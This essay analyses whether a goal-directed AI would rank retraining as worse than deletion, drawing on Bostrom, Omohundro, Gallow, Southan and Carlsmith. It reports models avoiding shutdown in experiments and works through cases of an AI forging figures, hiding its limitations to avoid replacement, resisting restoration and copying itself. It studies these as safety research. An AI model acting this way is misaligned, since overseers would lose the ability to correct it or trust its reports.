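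The reply is more persuasive for present-day models, which have many goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. Models that strongly wanted to keep running would probably not have stopped resisting so easily, though a model has little to lose in a maths exercise.

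Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, accepts a similar limit on the argument that capable agents will want to weaken human control. The argument applies only to an agent that treats its goal as settled. By this, Clark means that the agent doesn't expect human intervention to tell it anything about what its goal should be or to correct its mistakes in pursuing it. Under suitable conditions, an agent that is unsure of its goal will prefer to leave people the power to overrule it.

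Clark's argument also requires the agent to have complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley has proposed building agents that don't meet this requirement because they have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. Such an agent would have little reason to avoid deletion, which shortens its run. It could still object to retraining, which may make what happens during the run worse without changing its length.

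### How often random desires favour keeping them

We can't tell from these exceptions how common they are. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow approaches this question by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires. Each way the world could go gets a random score for how much the agent wants it. Gallow then asks how likely the agent is to prefer one choice to another.

In a single choice between any two acts, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one. It becomes more likely to prefer keeping its desires only when it has a later choice to make. Suppose it will eventually choose between *a* and *b*, and that changing its desires now would lead it to choose *a*. If it cares only about which of the two it gets, then half the time it already prefers *a*, so it neither gains nor loses by the change and has no reason to keep its desires. The other half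 of the time it prefers *b* and should keep them.

Gallow also lets the agent care about whether its desires change. Changing them then leads to one outcome, *a* with new desires, while keeping them lets the agent pick the better of *a* and *b* with its old desires. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If the agent's scores for these three outcomes come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is exactly two in three. The chance rises with the number of options the agent would have if it kept its desires, and with nine options it would be nine in ten.

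This supports Bostrom only modestly. Gallow had no natural way to say which decisions a superintelligent agent would face, and in some of them the bias would disappear. In one example, an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right button, and pressing the right one makes it want the left again. The agent could protect its goal by pressing nothing, but then it would never press the left button. If it lets its goal change back and forth, half of its presses will be on the left.

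Gallow found no general bias towards survival. In an online reply to a reader, Gallow explained that the result concerns only changes in desires, and an agent that dies has neither kept its desires nor changed them. Randomly chosen desires therefore give an AI somewhat more reason to fear retraining than deletion, though developers don't choose goals at random.

### What retraining needs in order to threaten an AI

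An announced retraining can make things worse by an AI's own standards only if the AI has certain properties and is in certain circumstances:

- It judges the future by the goals it has now. A hedonistic agent would ask only how satisfied it was going to be.
- It foresees that retraining will change what it does.
- It cares about what happens after the retraining, which a myopic agent does not.
- Its goals do not already make it accept the update, whether through a design like Hudson's, doubt about its own goal or enough respect for the people asking.
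- Its future work matters to its goal, and the new goal would make it do that work less well.
- It does not expect the change to bring something worth more than the loss, such as a farmer's trust or better planning skills.
- It cannot cheaply refuse or prevent the update, as the standard network in the fruit experiment could.

The forest AI has the first three properties if we assume it is far-sighted and understands retraining. It has the fourth because it cares only about forests. The other three depend largely on the agency, which chooses the new goal, controls how much the AI's work matters, and decides how well to protect the retraining process from interference.

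## The objection that giving up a goal is never irrational

Less forest will grow if the forest AI stops wanting it. Bostrom and Omohundro infer from this that the AI has a reason now to go on wanting forest. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this inference. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025), they argue that an agent does not act irrationally by giving up its goal, even if the goal then goes unachieved.

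### No moment of failure

One of their examples, slightly simplified, concerns Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, Monday and Tuesday. Marian knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on Monday. She paints all day and never presses it. On Tuesday she no longer cares what colour the wall is, so she leaves it half finished.

It seems that Marian must have gone wrong somewhere, but it is surprisingly hard to say when. In steps, the argument is:

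1. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. On Monday Marian has the goal, and she does Monday's share of the painting.
3. On Tuesday she does not finish the wall, but she no longer has the goal, so instrumental rationality does not require her to finish.
4. So at no time does she fail to take a required means to a goal she has at that time.
5. So losing the goal does not make her instrumentally irrational.

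The first step is close to the usual definition of instrumental rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), people are instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. Southan, Ward and Semler call this means-rationality and distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. We could criticise Marian's ends by arguing that a blue wall was worth having and that she should have kept wanting one.

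Bostrom can't apply this criticism to every AI. He claims that different agents will converge on the same instrumental goals whatever their final goals are, however pointless. Gallow observes that Bostrom advises humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about the means it would take to them. If there need be nothing good about wanting paperclips, an AI that stops wanting them need not be making a mistake. Any mistake would have to be in its choice of means.

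Southan claims only that giving up a goal doesn't violate instrumental rationality. In online discussions of the paper, Southan agrees that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually instrumentally rational. Southan also doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals.

### Gandhi without his morals

Gandhi's refusal of the pill that would make him want to kill looks like a counterexample to the claim that giving up a goal is never irrational. Southan replies that someone who believes an act is wrong may have a moral reason not to become a person who will do it. Bostrom can't rely on such a reason, because his argument doesn't assume that there are any moral truths.

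A person's well-being can also give them a reason to keep a goal. Southan imagines that the last person on Earth wants to have consistent values, then gives up this goal and adopts inconsistent values. If consistency was good for this person, giving it up was a mistake about their own interests. An AI may have no well-being, in which case it can't make this mistake.

The forest AI is therefore a good test of the objection. It has no moral beliefs and nothing can be good or bad for it, so the only possible reason against losing its goal is that less forest will grow. Southan doubts that this is enough to make giving up the goal irrational, and would say the same about people. Another of Southan's examples involves an AI that wants to destroy buildings, an altruist named Ally and an egoist named Egon. If someone said that Ally and Egon ought to protect their goals, Southan would ask why, and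 doubts that the answer would be convincing.

This reply partly explains why the Gandhi example is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out that his wish to prevent deaths is itself a reason to refuse the pill. Gandhi wants people to live, and he can see that they will die if he takes it.

### Deciding while the goal is still there

Perhaps Marian makes her mistake on Monday. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she can see that it won't be unless she presses the button. If she had thrown away her brushes on Monday, we would say that she acted irrationally that day, even though the wall went unpainted on Tuesday. Letting her goal lapse also leaves the wall unpainted.

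Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality by ensuring now that it will later lack the means to its goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. Marian's failure to paint the wall blue happens on Tuesday, when a blue wall is no longer her goal, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

This answer mistakenly places irrationality in the moment of failure. Someone who sets out early for the airport isn't irrational if a landslide blocks the road, while someone who leaves far too late is irrational even if the flight is delayed and they catch it. Irrationality depends on whether people took the steps their goal called for when they had to choose, and Marian didn't take them.

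A more formal version of the rule supports this reply. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* discusses a requirement due to the philosopher John Broome, in which every part has the same date. Suppose that at time *t* an agent

- intends some end *e*,
- believes that without a certain means *m*, *e* would not come about, and
- believes that *m* won't happen unless the agent itself intends it then.

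Rationality then requires the agent to intend *m* at *t*. On Monday, Marian intends the wall to be blue, believes that this depends on the button being pressed, and believes that nobody else will press it. So on Monday she ought to intend to press it, whatever she will want on Tuesday.

However, the rule forbids only a combination: intending the end, having the two beliefs and not intending the means. Marian can avoid the combination by pressing the button, but she can also avoid it by giving up her goal of a blue wall at the very moment when she would otherwise have to press. Philosophers call a requirement of this kind wide-scope, because it applies to the whole combination and doesn't tell the agent which part to change.

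Southan, Ward and Semler seem to be right about an agent that can drop a goal at will and does so immediately. Their argument is weaker for Marian, who still wants a blue wall all Monday while she lets herself lose that goal.

### What a maximiser would do

Even if giving up a goal is never irrational, some systems will predictably refuse to give one up unless they gain enough in return. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes a similar point about an AI that maximises a utility function and can foresee which actions would alter that function.

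Suppose the forest AI expects to plant 100 hectares a year for ten years, and someone offers to turn it into a delivery van scheduler after the second year. If nobody else would do the planting, accepting would mean 200 hectares are planted instead of 1,000, so the AI declines. It makes this comparison before the change, without considering whether it will still mind in year three.

Southan could accept all of this, because the paper is about what rationality requires, not how a particular kind of maximiser behaves. But Southan also suggests that an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still not mind losing it, if it regarded the goal's failure as irrelevant in any future where it no longer has the goal. In one example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a friend's cake on Tuesday. Declining is a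 failure by the old goal, but Southan doesn't count it as one because Ronya no longer has that goal on Tuesday.

This way of counting is hard to apply to forests. If the AI counts only the failures that occur while it wants forests, it expects none whether or not it changes, so it is indifferent. If it counts only the hectares planted while it wants forests, it expects 1,000 without the change and 200 with it, so it strongly prefers not to change. An AI that just wants more forest has no reason to use either count.

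Both methods also make the value of a hectare depend on what the AI wants when the trees are planted. That would make the goal partly about the AI itself, and the forest AI by definition has no goals that are even partly about itself.

### What it means to have a goal

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. We revise our intentions all the time, and often there is nothing wrong with that, as when someone who intends to spend the summer in Lisbon loses interest. Most writers on AI use "goal" to mean the standard by which a system compares possible futures. An agent with such a standard will also use it to judge futures in which the agent no longer has that standard.

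A reader's comment on *To what degree do we have goals* illustrates the difference with two buttons. Someone who wants peace on earth would not press a button that removed this desire, because the wars would go on. But someone who "wants" heroin might gladly press one that removed the craving, and consider the problem solved. A craving is a problem for the person who has it, so losing it can be as good as satisfying it. The forest AI's goal is like the wish for peace.

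The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that a tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what it is to have an intention or desire at all. Suppose an agent saw that its goal was about to disappear and did nothing, even though it could have saved the goal without any sacrifice. If the suggestion is right, we might reasonably doubt that the agent had the goal in the first place.

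Southan concedes that "timing problem" is a poor name, left over from an earlier version of the argument, and has been working on a further paper about the nature of goals. Southan also finds it plausible that developers will build AIs that judge the whole future by the values they have now. People are roughly like this, present models seem to be a little like it, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are not. But saying that an AI judges the future this way is an assumption about how that particular AI works. Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold for almost any superintelligence, including one utterly unlike us, and Southan thinks instrumental rationality alone can't establish it.

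*Revisiting the shutdown problem* cites the timing paper alongside Gallow's work as pushback against instrumental convergence. The two criticisms don't fit together well, so a sceptic about goal preservation can't simply combine them. Gallow lets the agent judge a change of desires by the desires it has beforehand, and finds a modest bias towards keeping them. Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal for this reason.

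### When someone else changes the goal

Southan says the paper is about intentional changes of goal, not accidental ones. Retraining as a sanction is not quite either, because the agency makes the change, but the AI knows about it beforehand and can affect whether it happens.

Suppose the conservation agency announces that if an AI forges seedling figures, the agency will retrain it to schedule vans instead. The AI has to decide whether to forge the figures while it still wants forests. Even if it forges them, it will go on wanting forests until the agency finds out and retrains it. In this respect it is in the same position as Marian on Monday. But Marian might simply stop caring about the wall, while the AI can't stop wanting forests on its own, assuming that it can't rewrite its own weights.

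Broome's rule doesn't quite settle what the AI should do, because it covers only means that the agent believes are necessary. Honesty isn't strictly necessary for growing forests if a forger might get away with it, so we have to compare expected hectares again. As before, suppose that honesty brings 1,000 hectares, an undetected forgery brings 1,500, and the agency has an even chance of catching a forger. If the agency catches the AI and retrains it, only 200 hectares will grow. Forging then brings an expected 850 hectares (half of 200 plus half of 1,500), so honesty is better.

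An AI that ignored any shortfall after losing its goal would instead forge the figures. It would treat getting caught as no worse than honesty, and so value forging at 1,250 hectares (half of 1,000 plus half of 1,500).

Southan, Ward and Semler's answer to the delay objection seems to permit this. On their view, means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal that it will no longer have when the failure comes. When the forests go unplanted, the AI will want punctual vans and will no longer care about the forests.

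But suppose the agency had made a different threat: if the AI forges the figures, the agency will leave it alone but get a charity to retrain the charity's own forest planner, and the same 800 hectares will go unplanted. The AI would still have its goal when that happened, so it would have to count the loss. The exception therefore lets the AI ignore the loss of 800 hectares if its own goal changes but not if the other planner's does, which is odd because the AI doesn't care who plants the trees.

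The exception also has awkward results for people. A mother who wants her children to have enough money after she dies will no longer have that goal, or any other, by the time they run short. If she lets her life insurance lapse for no reason, most of us would say she has acted irrationally by her own standards. Southan, Ward and Semler could reply that their exception covers only goals that an agent gives up, and that the mother's goal ends because she dies. But the forest AI doesn't give up its goal either, since the agency takes it away. If they narrow the exception to exclude the mother, it is hard to see why it should still cover retraining.

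The objection therefore does little to weaken the threat against the forest AI, which counts every hectare no matter when it grows, but it does more to weaken the general claim that any sufficiently intelligent AI must fear retraining. The agency can't infer from intelligence alone that its AI fears retraining, so it needs evidence about how the AI makes decisions. For instance, it could offer the AI a few extra hectares now in exchange for a later change of goal that would lose many more. If the AI understood the offer and readily accepted, a threat of retraining would probably not deter it from forgery. Such an AI might be easy to correct, since it would have little reason to resist, but the agency would need some other way to prevent forgery.

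Deletion may be no better a threat than retraining. An AI that disregards whatever happens after it stops wanting forests could disregard its own deletion on the same grounds, because a deleted AI wants nothing. The forest AI cares about what happens to forests after either penalty, so it judges each one by how much forest would be lost.

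## Whether retraining costs such an AI more than deletion

The conservation agency has to decide whether to announce retraining or deletion as the penalty for forged seedling figures. The forest AI has no wish to exist for its own sake, so it ranks the two penalties by what happens to forests after each of them. It may therefore not rank deletion as the harsher one, though most people would guess that it is because it resembles a death sentence.

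### Kept, deleted or retrained

Let *K* be the value of the future, by the AI's present goal, if the agency keeps the AI unchanged and lets it go on working. Let *D* be the value if the agency deletes it, and *R* the value if the agency retrains it. Each is an average over everything the AI thinks might happen afterwards. The AI's losses are then

loss from deletion = *K* − *D*

loss from retraining = *K* − *R*.

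The AI loses more from retraining than from deletion exactly when *R* is less than *D*. *K* drops out of the comparison because it appears in both losses. A brilliant forest planner has more to lose than a mediocre one, but this alone does not determine which penalty it should fear more.

*K* does affect how much the choice matters. Suppose *R* is 5 points below *D*. If the AI loses 80 points from deletion, it loses 85 from retraining, about 6 per cent more. If it loses only 10 points from deletion, it loses 15 from retraining, or 50 per cent more.

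To benefit from being kept, a forest AI needs computers to run on as well as weights on a disk. Salib and Goldstein imagine a law that forbids companies to delete a misaligned model. A company could obey the law and still give nearly all its computers to a better-aligned successor, which Salib and Goldstein compare to starving the original. With so little computing power, a forest AI would still exist and still want forests, but by its own standards it would be hardly better off than if the company had deleted it.

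### Five cases

To illustrate, we can score the future by how much new forest it contains, with 100 for the amount the AI expects if the agency keeps it. Some forest would grow even without the AI, because other charities plant trees and abandoned fields seed themselves. We can assume that world scores 20. If nothing replaces the AI, deletion therefore lowers the score by 80 points.

| New goal after retraining | What follows deletion | *R* | *D* | Loss from retraining | Loss from deletion |
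|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated: punctual delivery vans | No successor | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Rival: holiday homes on the same land | No successor | 15 | 20 | 85 | 80 |
| Opposed: as little forest as possible | No successor | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Part of the old goal survives | No successor | 36 | 20 | 64 | 80 |
| Rival: holiday homes on the same land | 60 per cent chance of a successor that builds holiday homes | 15 | 17 | 85 | 83 |

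If the agency retrains the forest AI to schedule vans, the AI will neither help nor harm forests, so forests will do as well as if the agency had deleted it. The AI would be indifferent between retraining and deletion, even though it would keep running for years after retraining.

An AI that builds holiday homes wants the same cheap hillsides as the charities that plant trees. It outbids them for some of the land, so the score falls from 20 to 15. An AI that wants as little forest as possible undoes all the planting that others do, so the score falls to 0.

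In the fourth case, the retrained AI still does a fifth of the good it used to do for forests. That adds 16 points to the 20 there would be without it, so the AI would much rather be retrained than deleted.

The last case returns to holiday homes but no longer assumes that nothing follows deletion. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the agency buys another, equally good system to build the homes, *D* is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20, or 17. Retraining is still worse, but only by 2 points.

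In most of these cases the two penalties are fairly close, because the main effect of both is to remove a capable forest planner. That loss accounts for 80 points in every case without a successor. What the retrained AI does afterwards usually changes the total much less. Without a successor, retraining would be twice as bad as deletion only if it lowered the total by 160 points, which would require *R* to be −60.

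The agency might also announce that it will retrain a forger without naming the new goal. Suppose the AI expects an unrelated goal with a probability of 50 per cent, a rival one with 30 per cent, an opposed one with 10 per cent, and partial survival of its old goal with 10 per cent. *R* is then 10 + 4.5 + 0 + 3.6, or 18.1. The AI would lose 81.9 from retraining and 80 from deletion, so a slight change in its guesses could reverse which loss is larger.

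### How much harm a new goal could do

A van scheduler leaves forests alone only if its job is modest. Scheduling vans for one firm takes hardly any land, but a superintelligent system that cared only about punctual vans might want wide, straight roads everywhere, including where forests now stand. According to Omohundro, most goals are easier to achieve with more money, computing power and raw materials, so a capable system will try to get more of them whatever its goal. If other people own these resources, the system has a reason to acquire them by trade, manipulation or theft, unless its goals also include something that counts against doing so.

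An unrelated goal can therefore become a rival as the AI gains power. If the AI is very powerful and no equally powerful system would replace it, *R* could be well below *D* for almost any new goal that did not include forests.

Scores can also be negative if we subtract existing forest that somebody cuts down. Suppose the AI thinks that retraining has a 95 per cent chance of producing a harmless van scheduler and a 5 per cent chance of producing something that destroys enough old forest to bring the score to −380. Then *R* is 19 − 19 = 0, the same as if the agency were certain to give it an opposed goal. An AI that weighted each outcome's value by its probability would rate this retraining as much worse than deletion, even though it would very probably turn out no worse. Retraining has much less room to turn out unexpectedly well, because the AI already does about as much for forests as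 it can, and *R* is unlikely to be far above 100.

Whether retraining is likely to give an AI a goal truly opposed to its current one depends on who does the retraining. Omohundro warns that if someone damages or maliciously changes a system's utility function, its behaviour could become diametrically opposed to its current goals, as when the arsonist makes a book lover burn books. But a developer with ordinary business reasons for retraining a model usually wants it to do some other job, and few jobs involve preventing forests from growing. The agency would have to deliberately train the AI to work against forests, and would then have to deal with the AI's behaviour itself.

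### When some of the old goal survives

The case where *R* is 36 fits Omohundro's observation that defeated systems would prefer a change that preserves some of their goals to complete destruction. Omohundro also expects that criminal systems may agree to be "rehabilitated" to avoid incarceration, by adding respect for the law to their utility functions. For the forest AI, this could mean wanting honest accounts as well as forests. It would lose whatever it might have gained from future forgeries, but it would go on planting. By its present standard, it should prefer this to deletion unless the agency had an equally good successor ready.

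In Hudson's fruit experiment, too, an updated network kept picking ripe fruit, which its old goal had also rewarded, whereas a network that had stopped altogether would have picked nothing.

Only a little of the old goal has to survive to outweigh a mildly harmful new one. Suppose the retrained AI builds holiday homes, which takes 5 points away from forests, but also keeps a fraction *f* of the 80 points of good it used to do. Then

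*R* = 20 − 5 + 80*f*.

This equals 20, the value after deletion with no successor, when *f* is 5/80, or about 6 per cent. If the new goal did 20 points of harm, a quarter of the old contribution would have to survive to offset it. So an AI facing a rival goal should hesitate to conclude that retraining is worse than deletion unless it expects very thorough retraining.

### What a successor does to the comparison

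*D* may be much higher than 20, because an owner who deletes one system often buys another. As Salib and Goldstein point out, software companies routinely replace older, buggier versions with new ones that fit the company's goals more reliably. A conservation agency that deleted a dishonest forest planner would probably look for an honest one. If the new planner grew nearly as much forest, *D* might be 95, and the old AI would lose only 5 points by being deleted.

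The agency's needs also determine what it would retrain the AI to do. If the agency still wants forests, it will either train its planner to be honest or replace it with an honest one, and forests will do well in both cases. If the agency has given up on forests and needs vans scheduled, it will either retrain the planner for that or delete it and buy a van scheduler. *D* and *R* therefore tend to rise and fall together. This is another reason the two penalties are often close, and it applies even when the losses are small.

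For such an AI, retraining and deletion can differ in how bad they are when a retrained AI would do a different job from a replacement, or when a deleted AI would not be replaced. The agency might have enough money to retrain an AI it already owns but too little to buy a new one. Or a developer might delete a model because storing it was unsafe, and then find that nobody wanted to pay for another forest planner.

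A small chance of a good successor matters more to the forest AI than a large chance of a mildly bad one. In the last row of the table, a 60 per cent chance of a successor that builds holiday homes lowered *D* by 3 points. A 10 per cent chance of an equally good forest planner, with no successor otherwise, would raise it by 8 points, from 20 to 28, because a good planner adds 80 points to the world and the builder takes away only 5.

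*D* can even be higher than *K*. If the agency would replace the AI with a better planner, worth 110 points, deletion would be a gain of 10 by the AI's own standards. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a similar implication of Elliott Thornley's theorem. The assumptions that make some agents try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed also make an agent reliably press it if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. The agency's threat could then encourage forgery, if being caught was the quickest way for the AI to get itself replaced.

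*Existential Indifference* (2026) gives a similar example, of an AI whose final goal is to preserve and expand human knowledge. After five years of work, it knows a great deal about current research programmes. According to the paper, a version with a strong preference to keep existing would be expected to hold back information that would make it easier to replace, and to make itself seem more indispensable than it is. A version that is indifferent to its own existence would instead tell people about its limitations and support a more capable successor. It might still resist a shutdown that was bad for human knowledge.

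Even an AI with no interest in itself could hold back information and exaggerate its importance if it thought that any likely replacement would do the job badly. Its behavior depends on whether *D* is above or below *K*, so indifference to its own existence is not enough to make it easy to replace.

### Other systems with the same goal

Deletion, as defined here, destroys every copy of the AI's weights, but other systems may pursue the same outcome. Suppose a charity runs an equally good planner that would take on most of the forest AI's projects. The world without the forest AI might then score 90 instead of 20, and deletion would lower the score by only 10 points.

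If the agency retrained it to build holiday homes and this still took 5 points away from forests, retraining would leave forests 15 points worse off. An opposed goal that still did 20 points of harm would leave them 30 points worse off, three times the loss from deletion. When the AI was irreplaceable, the same two new goals made retraining only 6 and 25 per cent worse than deletion. The choice of penalty therefore makes the largest proportional difference when others are already pursuing the AI's goal well, because losing the AI then does forests very little harm and almost all the remaining danger comes from what it might be retrained to do.

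When multiple copies of the forest AI are running, the losses in the table apply only if the agency retrains or deletes all of them. Salib and Goldstein suggest that if millions of copies have identical goals and can coordinate, they are best described as a single decision-maker. Retraining one copy is then like taking away a small part of that decision-maker's capacity.

The AI might also arrange for others to carry on its work. Omohundro expects systems to protect themselves by making copies or by creating proxy agents that promote the same utility function. The forest AI could more innocently teach the agency's staff its planting methods and publish its maps. Any of these steps would raise both *D* and *R*, so the AI would lose less from either penalty. A threat may therefore be much weaker against an AI that has had years to prepare than against the same AI on its first day.

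Hudson discusses the dangerous version of this, in which an agent that accepts correction builds another that does not. It might do so because making the second agent correctable takes extra computing power, or because people could later change that agent's goal as well. Hudson's remedies include penalising the creation of such agents and extending the corrigibility transformation, which makes an agent willing to accept updates, to every agent it creates. Neither would stop the forest AI from teaching people to plant trees, and the agency would presumably not want to stop it.

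### Whether anyone could undo the change

So far we have assumed that the agency keeps no backup. Suppose instead that it keeps the old weights, and that everyone expects it to restore the old AI after one year of a ten-year planting programme. Suppose also that forests grow at an even rate over the programme. If the AI is shut down for that year with no successor, it loses a tenth of 80, or 8 points. If it is retrained to build holiday homes for that year, it loses a tenth of 85, or 8.5 points. The two losses are again close, and both are small.

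The retrained AI may object to the restoration, however. It now wants holiday homes, and the argument from goal-content integrity gives it the same kind of reason to protect this goal as the forest AI had to protect forests. A model in storage does nothing. Suppose the retrained AI has a 20 per cent chance of talking the agency out of restoring the old version, and the agency would certainly have restored a model that was merely switched off. Retraining then has an expected cost of

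0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 85 = 23.8 points,

about three times the cost of a year in storage. A reversible retraining is therefore less reversible than it looks if the new version has some say in the matter.

Without a backup, the position changes. Nobody can bring back the old model after either penalty, but the forest AI does not mind whether it is the one that grows the forests. A retrained model may still know how to plant trees, so a later manager might find it cheaper to turn it back into a forest planner than to train a new one from nothing. If the chance of this is *c*, and we ignore the lost time, a model retrained to build holiday homes gives

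*R* = 15 + 85*c*.

This is higher than 20 if *c* is more than about 6 per cent. After deletion there is no model to turn back, so the only hope is a successor that someone builds separately.

### Hudson's equivalence and Bostrom's ranking

Hudson remarks that shutdown is a special case of changing an agent's goal, in which the new goal is to shut down immediately. The value of deletion with no successor is therefore the value of *R* for that goal. We could rank all possible new goals by how much forest they would lead to. A goal of growing forests would be near the top, at 100, one of preventing them would be at 0 or lower, and shutting down immediately would be at 20. Retraining is worse than deletion if the new goal falls below 20, and better if it falls above. Neither is worse in general, because there are possible goals on both sides of 20.

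A system trained to want to shut down might not behave like a deleted one, though. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a person who wants an agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful, but an agent that confuses means with ends may start to treat each step as rewarding in itself. It then has a perverse reason to stay on and keep taking these steps, which cannot happen with a model whose weights nobody has any more.

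Hudson suggests that changing an agent's goal is like shutting it down and replacing it with a different agent. So we can think of *R* as what *D* would be if the retrained model were the successor. The forest AI can then find out which penalty is worse just by comparing how good the two possible replacements would be for forests.

The retrained model would usually be more effective than a newly bought system, because it would keep what it had learned about which landowners are short of money and how the grant system works. If a newly bought system took only half as much land for holiday homes as the retrained AI would, it would leave the score at 17.5 instead of 15. With a 60 per cent chance of such a system, *D* would be 18.5, and retraining would be worse by 3.5 points instead of 2. If the new goal helped forests, the same knowledge would count in favour of retraining.

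The equivalence holds only for agents that do not care which of the two systems is "really" them. It need not conflict with Bostrom's view that goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because an agent that puts its goals before its survival would not necessarily rather be deleted than retrained. A small table shows why. It assumes that any successor that wants forests plans as well as the AI does, and that a system without this goal leaves forests alone.

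| | Some capable system works for forests | No such system does |
|---|---|---|
| The AI still runs | 100 | 20 |
| The AI is gone | 100 | 20 |

The AI's survival doesn't affect the score in either column, but whether something capable still works for forests changes it by 80 in either row. Bostrom is right in this sense, since survival matters to such an AI only as a way of getting the goal pursued. But retraining for an unrelated task and deletion without a successor both end up in the right-hand column. We can learn from the ranking what the AI would want to preserve under either penalty, but not which penalty would preserve more of it.

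### An AI that also wants to exist

People, unlike the forest AI, usually value their own survival for its own sake. Suppose a second AI wants forests just as much but also gives 10 points to its own continued existence. It would lose 90 points if it were deleted with no successor, whereas the forest AI would lose 80. How much it would lose from retraining depends on whether it thinks it would survive the change.

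If the AI regards the retrained system as itself with different interests, it keeps the 10 points. It then loses 85 points by being retrained to build holiday homes, as before, and deletion is worse. If it thinks that an AI with other goals would be somebody else, it loses the 10 points whether it is retrained or deleted. It then loses 95 points by being retrained, which is again 5 more than by being deleted.

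Because the two penalties are close in this case, a fairly weak wish to exist can reverse their order. A wish worth more than 5 points is enough if the AI thinks it would survive retraining. If retraining would give it an opposed goal, the wish would have to be worth more than 20 points. An agency that punished an AI with such a wish would have to know something about what the AI counted as itself, which makes no difference to the forest AI.

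Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that what a model has learned to call "I" can change its answers about being replaced. They trained versions of five open-weight models on short dialogues that stated what the model was and when it would end, without expressing any wish to continue. One version learned that it was its objective, another that it was its weights, and another that it was the process now running. A maintainer then proposed to shut down the model's current deployment, delete its parameters and hand over its work. The table gives the share of answers that approved the proposal.

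| What the model learned that it was | Approved an identical substitute | Approved an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (original models) | 47% | 58% |
| Its objective | 95% | 52% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | 11% | 5% |

The models that identified with their objective accepted deletion almost every time when an identical substitute would take over, as the forest AI would. Those that identified with the running process mostly refused both substitutes, because that process would end either way. They are more like an agent that wants to exist for its own sake, for which a good successor does little to make up for being deleted.

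The comparison with the forest AI is loose, however. The identical substitute had the same weights, preferences, memory and objective, so the 95 per cent does not show that the objective alone was enough. Hao and Ho also did not say whether anyone else would pursue the objective if an unrelated system took over, which an AI that cared only about the world would need to know before answering. A model that has learned to say it *is* its objective may accept a substitute because it expects to survive as that substitute, whereas the forest AI would accept one it regarded as entirely separate from itself, provided that it planted as many trees.

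## How much of a goal survives retraining

So far we have assumed that retraining does exactly what the agency intends, so that an AI retrained to schedule vans wants only punctual vans. But the forest AI can lose only as much as training changes, and in practice training may leave much of the old goal in place, affect the AI's conduct only in some situations, or alter things nobody meant to alter.

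### What training adjusts

Nobody yet knows how to find a final goal among a model's weights and swap it for another, so developers train the model's behaviour instead. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example answers, and a program adjusts the weights to make those answers slightly more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers and shifts the model towards the better one and away from the worse.

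These nudges depend on what the model does, regardless of why. Suppose the agency rewards the forest AI for punctual vans. The AI may come to want punctual vans for their own sake. Or it may only develop a habit of scheduling vans when a dispatcher asks, and keep favouring forests the rest of the time. If the training consists only of dispatchers' requests, both versions earn full reward.

Some methods also hold the model close to where it started. PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, looks for the weights that maximise

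expected score − *β* × distance from the starting model.

The distance measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty for that movement. With a large *β*, much of the old model survives by design.

### Carlsmith's doubts about stable goals

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether a goal could come through training more or less intact. The discussion starts from what Carlsmith calls the classic goal-guarding story, about an AI with a goal that reaches beyond its training. The story makes three claims:

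1. The AI's goal will usually fare better if capable agents pursue it in future.
2. If the AI already behaves as the training rewards, the goals it ends up with will be close enough to its present ones for it to want them to succeed. If it behaves otherwise, they will be less so.
3. The surviving goals will later have enough influence to make this worthwhile.

The first claim is goal-content integrity again, which Carlsmith finds plausible. The middle claim, the *goal-guarding hypothesis*, is the one that matters for the agency because it concerns how much of a goal survives retraining.

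The extreme form of this idea, which Carlsmith calls the *crystallization hypothesis*, is that goals stop changing once the AI is aiming at whatever earns reward. The argument is that changing the AI's aim at that point would only lower its score, so training makes the AI more capable and leaves its deeper reasons alone. If this were right, a forest AI that did its best to schedule vans from the first day would finish retraining as a better scheduler that still wanted forests, so retraining would be almost no threat to it.

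Carlsmith doubts that the AI's goal would survive retraining intact, and gives an analogy. A long-lived altruist with no interest in bricks agrees to stack them in a desert for a million years, in return for billions of dollars to spend on good causes. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make whatever led to better stacking more likely and whatever led to worse stacking less likely. The altruist seems more likely to come to love a well-laid row of bricks and feel revulsion at a crooked one than to come out unchanged except for being superb at stacking, as they might have hoped.

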